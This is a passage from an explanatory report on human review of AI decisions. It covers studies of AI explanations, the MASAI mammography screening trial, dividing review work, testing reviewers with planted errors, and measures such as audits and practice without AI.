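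The problem was greatest when the AI recommended rejection. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, which says explanations suppressed "productive overrides", when people correctly rejected the AI's advice. Screeners turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed.

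Marusich and colleagues found the same pattern without relying on a panel. Their 320 participants predicted facts such as whether a student had passed a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction and, in most groups, a written explanation. The explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Reviewers may also prefer not to read an explanation. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the predictions and avoided the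 explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so they were probably not just saving themselves the effort of reading. A bank that makes explanations optional may therefore learn little about discrimination from its reviewers.

Even so, the 2026 meta-analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. The dermatology study shows how explanations can raise laypeople's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations, compared with 4.8 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence. With explanations they deferred to the AI more, which helped on the ten images it got right and hurt on the two it got wrong. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would produce the larger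 overall gain whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were, which is when deferring to it helps.

The link may have other causes, including unrelated differences between the experiments. Berger and colleagues, who re-analysed the older studies, suggest that explanations help when people also learn whether each answer was right. But Marusich's participants got this feedback after every case and still did not benefit, perhaps because 20 cases were too few. Explanations may also help reviewers who have their own information. In a second experiment by Chan, explanations improved decisions when they complemented what participants already knew, but participants undervalued them.

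### Dividing the work

An institution can also use AI to decide how many people should examine a case. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this practice with a system in which AI scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

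*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of the two methods. Its main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
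|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That reduction implies about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two.

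The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the new method was not more than 20 per cent worse. Headlines that AI cut interval cancers by 12 per cent go further than the evidence, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase.

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell how many belong to each group.

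MASAI was a large trial in routine screening, so it is strong evidence that AI can reduce human work without making results worse. It does not support removing people altogether, since a radiologist read every examination. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of allocating readers from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

Such a division depends on the AI identifying the cases that need more attention, and a system with high overall accuracy can still do this poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's outputs but 29.6 per cent of the other's.

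Some researchers would leave part of the work unreviewed. Reviewing half of the outputs is enough to preserve diagnostic accuracy, according to the title of a randomised trial presented at a cardiology congress in August, *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026). Even if average accuracy holds up, a hospital would need to know whether the unreviewed half contained any rare but dangerous mistakes.

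### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Whichever design an institution chooses, it needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. A checklist can confirm that they have training and an override button, but not that they catch mistakes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which reviewers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect and correct its wrong outputs. Asking reviewers how well they perform cannot replace this kind of test. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants felt confident while missing defects, because their generic checks could not reveal them.

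Planted errors provide the known answers that such a test needs. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for planting them, developed with a case from organic chemistry. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known error. The procedure still needs validation before anyone uses it in patient care. In an office, someone must also ensure that the planted error never takes effect. A county could use fictional voters, so that nobody would lose a vote if a reviewer missed the error.

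The number of planted errors depends on how precise the estimate must be. For an expected catch rate *c* and a margin of error *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, the number is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*².

If a manager cannot estimate the catch rate, the safest assumption is 50 per cent, which gives the largest *n*. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 97 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. If the office only wants to show that a reviewer catches more than 90 per cent, 29 catches in a row are enough, because a reviewer who catches 90 per cent or fewer has less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

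Suppose the benefits office, which handles 240 flags a day, has improved its software until only one flag in 500 is wrong. Planting 97 errors over 20 working days would add about five a day and raise the share of wrong flags from 0.2 to about 2.2 per cent. Reviewers would see mistakes far more often than usual and might catch more of them, so the test could overstate their normal performance. Planting one a day would distort the result less but take nearly five months. The 97 errors would also be enough to measure only the two reviewers' combined catch rate, and measuring each reviewer separately would take about twice as many.

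The office also has to measure false overrides. To estimate a false-override rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point, it needs about 750 outputs it knows to be correct. The planted errors must be realistic. Reviewers who catch every mistyped number may still miss a misapplied rule, so a single catch rate could hide their most important weakness.

Planted errors could also improve review. They give reviewers something to find even as the AI improves, so managers can keep up the incentive to check by paying for each catch. If a check takes effort worth $1 and finds 40 per cent of mistakes, and one output in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of $50 per catch would make checking worthwhile however accurate the AI became. This calculation is hypothetical, and a reviewer who learned to recognise the planted errors could earn the bonus without checking anything else.

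### Workload, audits and practice without AI

Researchers routinely use planted errors in experiments, but many other measures for improving everyday review are still proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several of the proposals in the table.

| Measure | Intended benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a sample of approvals | Reveals rubber-stamping | Proposed |
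| Requiring reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding | Stops agreement from being the easy option | Proposed |
| Training with cases in which the AI is wrong | Teaches reviewers what its mistakes look like | Proposed; general AI training left physicians vulnerable |
| Limiting workload | Leaves time for proper checks | Indirect, from studies of time pressure |
| Regular practice without AI | Preserves the reviewer's own skill | Indirect, from studies of deskilling |

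The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists relied more on AI advice when time was short, and their errors were more severe. But they did not abandon correct judgements because of wrong advice any more often.

Extra time may not help if the work is badly organised. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

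Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and the tutors also liked being able to share cases with colleagues. But changing the interface could not show them whether their work mattered, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study was small and measured the tutors' experience, so it does not show that they caught more mistakes.

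Practice without AI is meant to counter the loss of skill that may have occurred among the Polish endoscopists, but patients could get worse care on the days when their doctors work unaided. Judging first could avoid that problem, because doctors would practise on each case and still see the AI's answer before acting. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might preserve skills, although it takes longer and their trial did not test the idea. The doctors' initial answers would also give the hospital a continuous record of how well they perform without AI, which could reveal a decline before the system failed.
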